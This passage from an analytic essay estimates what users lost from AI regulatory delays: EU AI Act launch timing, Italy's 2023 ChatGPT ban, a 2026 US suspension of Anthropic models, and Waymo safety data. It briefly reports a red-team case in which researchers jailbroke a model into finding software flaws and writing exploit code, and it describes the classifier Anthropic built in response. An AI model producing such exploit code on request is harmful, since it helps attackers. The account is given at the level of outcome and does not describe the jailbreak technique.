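Markeviciute argues that Europeans are still at a disadvantage when a delayed tool arrives, because Americans have already worked it into their routines, found new uses for it and become more productive. This is a serious argument when it comes to tools that change how a business runs, because a firm that gets each new tool three months late loses three months of gains every time. But Markeviciute also mentions that by the time a product reaches the EU, people elsewhere have written tutorials and developed ways of working with it. Europeans can copy those, so they should learn faster than the Americans did.

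Users can switch to a rival's model most easily when only one company is late, as Anthropic was in 2024. If a rule delays every company, users have only older models. The AI Act applies to every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, so it could have a larger effect than the disputes over Meta's training data, even if each delay were shorter.

### After the AI Act became enforceable

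On August 2, 2026, the EU gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission says its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Office describes talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and says it had already been holding them for a year.

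In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected some of the most advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks late while companies finished their compliance work, and suggested that the wait might be worth it. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the AI Office had not acted against any company by August 28. Companies were changing their products. Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text, Google and Meta promised similar tools, and OpenAI was publishing summaries of its training data. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described changes to the company's safety and transparency practices in line with the Act. Even Meta, the only leading Western developer that had refused to sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, said it would work with the AI Office.

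The clearest delays since August have affected personal agents, which are AI assistants that work in the background, read the user's email, browse the web and make purchases. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) give the dates for Meta's Muse. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* give the dates for OpenAI's Dots.

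| Agent and plan | United States | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | September 8 | November | December 7 |
| Dots, Pro plan | September 29 | December 2 | December 2 |
| Dots, Business Premium plan | September 29 | September 29 | September 29 |
| Dots, cheaper Plus plan | December 2 | December 2 | December 2 |

Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, began as a research preview on October 21 and had not reached European consumers by early December, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

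The AI Act is a poor explanation for these delays. Pro subscribers in Britain and Switzerland, where the Act does not apply, also had to wait for Dots. Business customers in the EU had Dots from the first day, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not depend on who the customer is. Data protection law is a better explanation. An agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what other people wrote to them, and when a business buys the service, the business takes on much of the legal responsibility for that data. Or OpenAI may have wanted to start with a smaller group. Few Europeans lost anything, because subscribers to the $20 plan got Dots on the same day as Americans.

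Muse allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Meta's earlier assistant reached the UK in October 2024 and the EU about half a year later. Muse reached the EU about a month after the UK. If enforcement of the AI Act were slowing Meta down, the gap between the UK and EU releases should have widened, but it shrank. This comparison covers only one company and two products, and iTouch.hu mentions another possible reason for the shorter gap, that the DMA's strictest duties don't currently cover Muse.

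Two other delays in 2026 are weak evidence about the effects of European rules. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, its most powerful model, only to organizations it chose, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got it three months after other partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The launch of GPT-5.6 slipped by some weeks in the summer because the US government was worried about the model's hacking abilities, Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

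Nobody seems to have repeated GovAI's count for the months since August, so delays to less prominent models may have gone unnoticed. Detecting a modest effect would take time. If the four companies release 50 models a year and the share that comes late to the EU rises from 2 percent to 6 percent, the difference is two models a year, which could easily be chance. Comparing the EU with the UK would help, since the AI Act applies only in the EU. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as education and biometrics, begin in December 2027 and August 2028. These rules apply to the products that companies build on the models, so their effects could be as hard to count as the GDPR's effects on apps.

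## Two government orders that took AI models offline

When a company launches an AI model late in Europe, outsiders can only guess how much a law contributed to the delay. The cause is much clearer when a government order takes a working product offline overnight. Such orders made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023 and, in June 2026, led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide for 18 days. In the formula for forgone benefit, *P*, the probability that the rule caused the loss, is close to one in both cases, and *T*, the time lost, is known, so only the size of the loss is uncertain.

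Such orders also affect people who would never volunteer for an experiment. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found that a growing number of software developers refuse to join its studies because they don't want to work without AI. The developers who still take part may be those who gain least from it, so the studies probably understate the benefit. An order takes the tool away from everyone, and nobody can prepare if it comes without warning.

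### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 a security flaw in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information for nine hours. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that on March 30 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting and storing personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, and risked a fine.

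The order was about data, but OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot for Italians without processing what they typed. On March 31, OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy. The press had given no hint of the block. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, complained that many young people, companies and start-ups used ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

OpenAI restored the service on April 28 after adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The ban therefore gave people some protection in return for the month without the service. Nobody has estimated the value of that protection, and the studies below cover only the losses from the ban.

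### The first estimate

On April 20, while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy, two economists at Monash University in Australia published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The paper estimated that the output of Italian software developers fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, which records the time of every public action. They followed 8,193 users, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Using difference-in-differences, they measured the change from the Monday and Tuesday before the ban to the Monday and Tuesday after it, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries.

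The 50 percent refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that its makers package for download. Among users who had listed an employer or other organization on their profile, about 2.4 percent published a release on a given day. After the ban, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, which is half of 2.4.

About 960 of the Italian users had listed an organization, so a drop of 1.2 percentage points on each of two days means only about 23 fewer releases than expected. The margin of error around the 50 percent estimate ranges from roughly 10 to 90 percent.

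Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured total activity, code submissions and a broader index of output. They repeated all four measures for users without an organization, then repeated both sets for the next three business days. Of the 16 results, only one, for releases, was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one such result would be 56 percent. In the researchers' favor, they had named releases as their preferred measure. But the word "output" in their summary suggests something much broader.

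Their evidence that people got around the ban is stronger. Many Italians searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country. Google scores a search's popularity from 0 to 100, and on the first working day after the ban, Italy's score for VPNs was 52 points higher than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. Over the week it averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent.

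Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers lost two days finding a way round the block and then went back to normal. The timing fits that explanation, but they didn't measure how long developers spent looking for a workaround or which of them had used ChatGPT before the block.

### The estimate that replaced it

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first paper with a larger study of the same event.

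| | April 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Days compared | Two before the ban, two after | Four before, four after |
| Main outcome | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any of several kinds of productive work that day |
| How they split the users | By whether the profile listed an organization | By whether the account dated from before 2017 |
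| Main result | About 50 percent fewer releases among users with an organization | No clear effect on overall output, and more output from newer accounts |

In the new study, the ban had no significant effect on the output of Italian users as a whole. The central estimate was a rise of about 3 percent, with a margin of error from a 4 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. Experienced users (those with older accounts) produced about as much as before, although they seemed to close fewer issues, the bug reports and tasks listed for a project. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted their proposed changes more often. The effect shrank over the following days.

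Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing down the less experienced programmers. In a test they cite, ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong, and people reading the answers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. Experienced programmers spot bad answers sooner. The researchers also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. If either explanation is right, the benefit per person in the formula was negative for these users, and the ban helped them for a few days. This is weak evidence about today's models, which make far fewer such mistakes.

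The new result also has weaknesses. Its main calculation allows activity in Italy to trend differently from activity elsewhere, but estimates both trends from only eight days of data. Without that adjustment, the overall output of Italian users showed a statistically significant rise of 5 percent, and the overall fall in closed issues disappeared. It is mainly the finding about less experienced users that holds with or without the adjustment, although Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as stable either way. That finding also survived a correction for testing many outcomes, and it did not appear when they tested false start dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one in April 2022.

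The study provides little evidence about people who relied on ChatGPT, because it doesn't identify them. If a tenth of Italian developers used it every day and lost 20 percent of their output, average output would fall by 2 percent, well within the study's margin of error.

Access to substitutes matters too. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were also available, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023, and the Claude app came the following year. Programmers therefore had a good substitute for some tasks, while people who used ChatGPT to write letters or study for exams mostly had to bypass the block or go without.

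The second paper does not directly show that the first was wrong, because releases are only a small part of its wider measure, and the much more common changes to code could hide a real drop in them. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, gives another reason to doubt the original figure. It found that successive AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of projects by only 50 percent, so AI had a smaller effect on finished work than on writing code. In the first Italian estimate, finished products fell by half while coding barely changed, which is the reverse of what one would expect from losing a tool that helps people write code.

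The same two economists, using the same event, website and basic method, first found that output had halved and later found no clear effect. Their advice changed much less, and they end both papers by urging policymakers to consider the economic cost of banning digital technology. Bertomeu and colleagues cited the early figure in October 2023 as evidence that the ban had affected programmers. A first estimate based on a rare outcome over two days should have a very wide range, even when the cause is certain.

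### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues used the stock market to study the whole economy. They divided Italian companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. The exposed group was made up of companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services. They left out finance, which is also highly exposed, partly because European banks were in turmoil that spring. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe.

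During the ban, exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value relative to the others. Outside Italy, exposed companies did 4.7 percent better than unexposed ones over those weeks, while in Italy they did about 4 percent worse. These gaps add up to 8.7 percent, and more than half of that is a relative gain elsewhere that exposed Italian companies missed. Smaller and younger companies did worse than large and old ones, which Bertomeu and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them catch up. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly when the ban began or when it ended.

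A 9 percent fall in share price is far more than a company could lose from a month without ChatGPT. A share price reflects all the profits that investors expect in the future. If a company makes a steady profit and investors want a return of 8 percent a year, one month's profit is worth 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.7 percent of the share price. The price should therefore have fallen by about 0.7 percent even if the ban had wiped out the company's entire profit for the month. A 9 percent loss equals more than 13 months of profit, and ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began.

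The figure makes more sense as a forecast. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest something similar, because exposed companies' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If so, the 9 percent reflects fears that mostly did not come true. But the lack of recovery also fits a simpler explanation, that something unrelated to ChatGPT was pushing these shares down.

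Bertomeu and colleagues checked whether exposed companies' shares react more to bad news about Italy by looking at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt. Those shares did not fall more than others then. The test doesn't rule out the effect of news about particular companies or industries. The calculation gives big companies more weight, and the information sector includes telecoms and media, so share price falls at a few large companies in April could produce much of the gap. Shares in the same country and industry also tend to move together, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the reported one.

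Bertomeu and colleagues also studied financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. They identified analysts in Italy by the country codes of their office phone numbers and compared them with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, which removes the effect of anything that happened to the company. The likelihood that the group in Italy issued at least one forecast in a month fell by 10.9 percent relative to the group abroad. The gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and to sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that some investors knew less than others.

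This is a more believable effect of losing a chatbot for a month, because analysts spend much of their time reading and writing. But the study compares the ban period with the three months before it, so if analysts in Italy usually slow down more in April than analysts abroad, some of the fall would be seasonal.

The published version, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, appeared in August 2025 as *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. Its abstract keeps the findings on analysts and wider trading gaps but does not mention the 9 percent. Software that detects AI-written text showed that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and the number of forecasts fell more among those whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. Their forecasts also became less accurate. The evidence therefore covers more of the causal chain than the GitHub studies do, from the order to AI use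 to the amount and quality of work.

This does not yet show a loss for the public. Some investors got fewer forecasts for a month and perhaps paid slightly more to trade. A trader who pays a wider gap between buying and selling prices loses money to the trader on the other side, so part of that cost is a transfer between Italians rather than a loss to Italy.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

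Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order used export controls, the rules that limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

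As in Italy, the order was narrower than the shutdown that followed. An American in Ohio lost access to Fable 5 both because of the order and because Anthropic couldn't tell her from a foreigner. If it had been able to check, only foreigners would have lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they now need such checks. If they add them, a second such order might harm Americans less, though the checks would have drawbacks too.

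The government cited national security. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

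Whether the order prevented any harm depends on what attackers could have done without Fable 5. Anthropic tested this and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Every model it tried could also write the same attack code. If that is right, the order prevented almost no harm from this technique, because attackers could have used another model. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it used, so anyone who has the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government has not published contrary evidence.

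Others blamed the company. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Others Kahn quotes suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. If they are right, the government would have taken no action had it not issued the order. If the government's concern was real, it would probably have asked for the same fix more quietly, and the order at most got the fix sooner.

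On June 26, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises are a benefit of the order if earlier testing catches a worse problem than the one Amazon found.

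The new classifier also causes losses that did not end on July 1, because it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic hasn't said how many. If the classifier wrongly sends an extra 5 percent of requests to the older model, users would lose as much in 360 days as they did in the 18-day suspension, when every request had to go elsewhere. A newer model will probably replace Fable 5 before then, so the suspension was likely the larger loss, but a full estimate has to include both.

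### What did users lose?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what users lost because of the suspension, and it would be difficult to measure. Researchers could compare Italians with the French when studying the Italian order, but in June 2026 the models disappeared everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected country to compare. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, too short for most people to build it into their work or for researchers to see what normal use looked like.

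Users also had close substitutes. Every other Claude model stayed online, including Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until that week, and so did competitors' models. As with Claude 3 Opus in Europe, a typical user lost only the difference between the best model and the next best, this time for 18 days.

The most widely circulated estimate was much larger. Traders Union's *Garry Tan* reports that Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, estimated that the ban would cost $12 million an hour in lost productivity. His figure is the product of four assumptions: that 5 million developers use advanced AI for coding, that each costs an employer $90 an hour, that Fable 5 had done 17.8 percent of the work over 48 hours, and that it made that work about 15 percent more productive.

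At that rate, the full 18 days of the suspension would come to $5.2 billion, but developers don't work around the clock. Those days included 12 weekdays, or 96 working hours. Tan's estimate also seems to count the whole 15 percent as lost, as if developers had no other AI to use. The table assumes, for illustration, that older models provide four-fifths of the gain. The last row also changes the share of work. In data from the payments company Ramp, cited by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the text that Anthropic's models processed for business customers a month after its launch. Its share of all AI coding would have been lower.

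| Assumptions | Loss per working hour | Loss over 96 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's own | $12 million | $1.15 billion |
| Older models provide four-fifths of the gain | $2.4 million | $231 million |
| The same, and Fable 5 does 6 percent of the work | $0.8 million | $78 million |

The last figure is about $16 for each of the 5 million developers. Like Tan's figure, it is not a measurement, but two reasonable changes reduce the estimate by more than 90 percent.

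The closest thing to data on whether users switched to other models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, found that Anthropic's share of the traffic fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 percent in the last full week of the suspension. The post attributes most of the loss to GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese model whose share rose from zero to 6.7 percent. But GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, four days after the order, and would have taken some customers from Anthropic even without the suspension.

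The same figures suggest that users did not suffer much. Total traffic grew by about a third in June. Anthropic's models processed roughly 4.6 trillion units of text in the week before Fable 5 was available, and its older models processed 5.6 trillion in the last week of the suspension. The figures show that people found other models to use, but not whether those models were as good as Fable 5.

Several sources describe the damage to Anthropic, which is a different question from whether the public lost benefits. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that the company's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a warning to investors in the company's stock market listing documents. That warning is about what could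 happen, and companies include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares FutureSearch's forecasts from before and after the order. The central forecast for annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The pessimistic forecast of the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls.

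Here too, investors seem to have reacted mainly to the chance of more orders. If Anthropic lost a sale to OpenAI or Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, that hurt its shareholders but hardly hurt the customer, who still got a model.

The few users of Mythos 5 probably had the most to lose. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits weaknesses in software better than any other, so its users had no equal substitute. A bank or power company that would have found a serious flaw in those weeks found it later or not at all, and an attacker may have found it first. American organizations got the model back after two weeks, but some foreign ones waited much longer. Only these organizations and Anthropic could estimate how many flaws they would have found in that time.

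Anthropic's records could also provide the missing measurement for Fable 5, because they show who used the model in its first three days and what those customers did afterwards. Comparing those customers' completed work before and during the suspension with that of similar customers who had stayed on Opus 4.8 would give a rough estimate of the suspension's effect. The estimate would probably be too high for the average user, because people who try a new model that early tend to expect the most from it.

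## Driverless cars and the deaths attributed to delay

Losing an AI model for 18 days inconvenienced its users and perhaps lost them some work. Supporters of driverless cars argue that if computers drive better than people, every year of delay leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites the US government's early estimate that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025.

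Some doctors also make this claim. Hospitalogy, a healthcare newsletter, quotes Graham Walker, a San Francisco emergency physician who helped launch an open letter on the subject, as saying "Humans kill 40,000 Americans a year with cars". The newsletter puts the death toll since 2014 at more than 450,000. Driverless cars could not have prevented most of those deaths, because Waymo, the largest operator, did not open its first public service until 2020, in Phoenix.

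A blog essay, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, explains why even a short delay might matter. Suppose driverless cars start at 0.25 percent of their eventual market and double every year. They fill the market in nine or ten years. If they start a year later, they fill it about a year later. Almost none of the benefit is lost in the first year because there are so few cars, but the country eventually loses about a year of the full benefit. The claim therefore depends on whether a delay now pushes back all later growth.

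Minneapolis is a current test of the claim. In September 2026, while Waymo was test-driving there, some council members proposed requiring driverless taxi companies to put a human monitor in the driver's seat. They cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Companies would have to pay the monitors at least a minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The final vote was due on October 1, and the mayor, who had criticized the measure, could veto it (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026).

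The ordinance could have nearly the same effect as a ban. If a monitor earns $16 an hour and the car averages 12 miles an hour, the monitor adds $1.33 to the cost of every mile. A driverless taxi saves money mainly by removing the driver's wage, so a company might well take its cars elsewhere.

### The RAND simulation

The best-known estimate of lives lost to delay is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organization. They compared allowing sales of driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across 500 possible futures, early release saved more lives in nearly all of them in the short term and in every one in the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

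RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures in detail.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average human driver | 10 percent better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90 percent safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80 percent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
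| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs 520,000 lives in this example. The delay is 20 years, so each year of it costs about 26,000 lives on average.

Like the Colorado jobs forecast, the simulation calculates what follows from its inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017) list these inputs in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*: how much people would drive without driverless cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how much extra travel those cars encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The user chooses all of these, and Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict them.

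A much simpler calculation shows which inputs matter most. It assumes that 50,000 people a year would die without driverless cars, whereas RAND's example assumes that travel and deaths grow. It also assumes that the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line to 80 percent and then stays there. With RAND's dates, early release saves about 1.05 million lives by 2070 and waiting saves 540,000, both close to RAND's totals. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

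| Assumption changed | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050,000 | 540,000 |
| The early cars are 90 percent safer from the first day | 1,080,000 | 540,000 |
| The early cars never become more than 10 percent safer | 120,000 | 540,000 |
| People adopt the later cars no faster than the early ones | 1,050,000 | 405,000 |
| Waiting takes 5 years instead of 20 | 1,050,000 | 1,080,000 |

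The safety of the cars at launch hardly affects the result, because few people own one in the early years. The result depends much more on whether the cars improve after launch. If the early cars stayed only 10 percent safer, waiting for better ones would save more than four times as many lives. The length of the wait matters just as much. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect in five years of testing, and buyers then adopted them faster because they trusted them, waiting would cause no additional deaths. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 of RAND's futures, but those futures cover only the assumptions that Kalra and Groves chose to vary.

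RAND argues for early release because cars learn from experience on the road, so a large fleet improves faster than a small one under test. This is plausible, but in the example early release makes the cars 90 percent safer only about five years sooner. Most of the difference in lives saved comes from the 20 years when delay means nobody can buy one. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.

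Waymo's safety record has partly settled the choice RAND studied. By the company's own figures for city streets, its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so they would meet a rule requiring cars to be 75 percent safer than people if regulators accepted injury crashes as the measure. RAND's early-release scenario has not happened, because in 2026 the cars are much safer than RAND assumed for their launch but drive a tiny share of the country's miles.

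### Waymo's record and how the company measures it

Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
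| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

Over the whole distance, this means 841 fewer crashes with injuries and 55 fewer with serious injuries or deaths, whoever was at fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it counts crashes in police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drive there. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all had Waymo addresses, set out these human rates in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023).

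Waymo then makes two adjustments that raise the human rate. The government estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the human figure to include them. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable. Without the one for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to 74 percent.

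The second adjustment matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. San Francisco accounts for about 60 percent of the 841 crashes avoided, so the total depends heavily on that rate.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, so they did not have to guess how many human crashes go unreported. They judged that 64 crashes met that test in 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas, with a margin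 of error from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

The result varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 3 percent more in Austin, where the sample was two crashes. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, so they probably understated its advantage in the crowded center. They put the rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the benchmark Waymo uses. Applying their overall rates to all 271 million miles gives about 330 police-reportable injury crashes avoided, compared with Waymo's 841. Waymo's figure includes minor injuries that nobody would report, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on which injuries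 are counted.

Even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for the number of miles driven, since no law requires companies to publish it. A third source of evidence is insurance claims. Waymo describes a study that the reinsurance company Swiss Re did with Waymo, which covers 25 million miles and finds 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reduction was 90 percent when compared only with recent car models, so the age of the cars people drive explains little of it.

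These checks leave little doubt that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. But that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An estimate of forgone benefit should compare Waymo's cars with whatever the passenger would have done instead. Someone who would have driven home drunk gains far more than the comparison with the average driver suggests, and someone who would have taken an Uber with a sober driver probably gains less. Waymo says that no public data exist on crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

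Waymo's safety record also looks better because its cars are often empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by just as much. I find that convincing for the crash rate, but taxis that drive empty between passengers also add traffic.

### Why deaths are harder to measure

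The claim is about deaths, for which there is much less evidence. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time.

At the human rate, we would expect six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Suppose Waymo's cars had been in three. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer by luck about 15 percent of the time, so nobody could be confident that Waymo's cars were safer. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths reliably, so it includes them in the category of serious injury or worse instead of reporting them separately.

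The usual alternative is to assume that deaths fall by as much as injuries. They might fall further, since the cars obey speed limits and can't be driven drunk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who caused the crash and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study leave out freeways, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less. Many Americans die on fast rural roads where no driverless taxis operate.

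### One city for one year

Waymo's mileage in Austin can serve as an estimate of how far its cars would have driven in Minneapolis without the ordinance. They had driven 3.2 million miles in Austin by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 21.1 million a year later, a difference of about 17.8 million. This is a generous estimate for Minneapolis, which has fewer than half as many residents and where a new service would have started small.

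| Over 17.8 million miles, at Austin's rates | Injury crashes | Serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 58 | 3 |
| Waymo | 9 | 0 |
| Crashes avoided | 49 | 3 |

At the human rate from the IIHS study, the same distance would include 0.4 fatal crashes. Even if the cars avoided every one, going without them would mean about one more death every two and a half years. Forty-nine injury crashes are a real loss, but they fall far short of the headline claim. In the simple version of RAND's model, moving the whole curve back one year leads to 36,000 more deaths by 2070. Minneapolis has about one in 800 Americans, so its share would be 45 deaths, more than 100 times the 0.4 estimated from the IIHS rate.

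Several of the factors in the formula for forgone benefit would reduce the 49 further. The calculation assumes that every driverless mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. If only half do, and the rest replace walking or buses or are extra travel, human drivers would have had 29 crashes and the cars would avoid 20. On the IIHS's narrower definition of an injury crash, drivers in Austin have 1.42 per million miles, so the cars could avoid at most 25 even if every driverless mile replaced a human-driven one. Snow could also change the answer, because Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, which makes its record poor evidence of how safe its cars would be in a Minnesota winter.

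A monitor rule also differs from a ban because, if Waymo paid for the monitors and kept operating, the computer would still do the driving and most of the safety benefit would remain. Residents would lose only the benefit of the rides that the higher price discouraged.

### The number of cars

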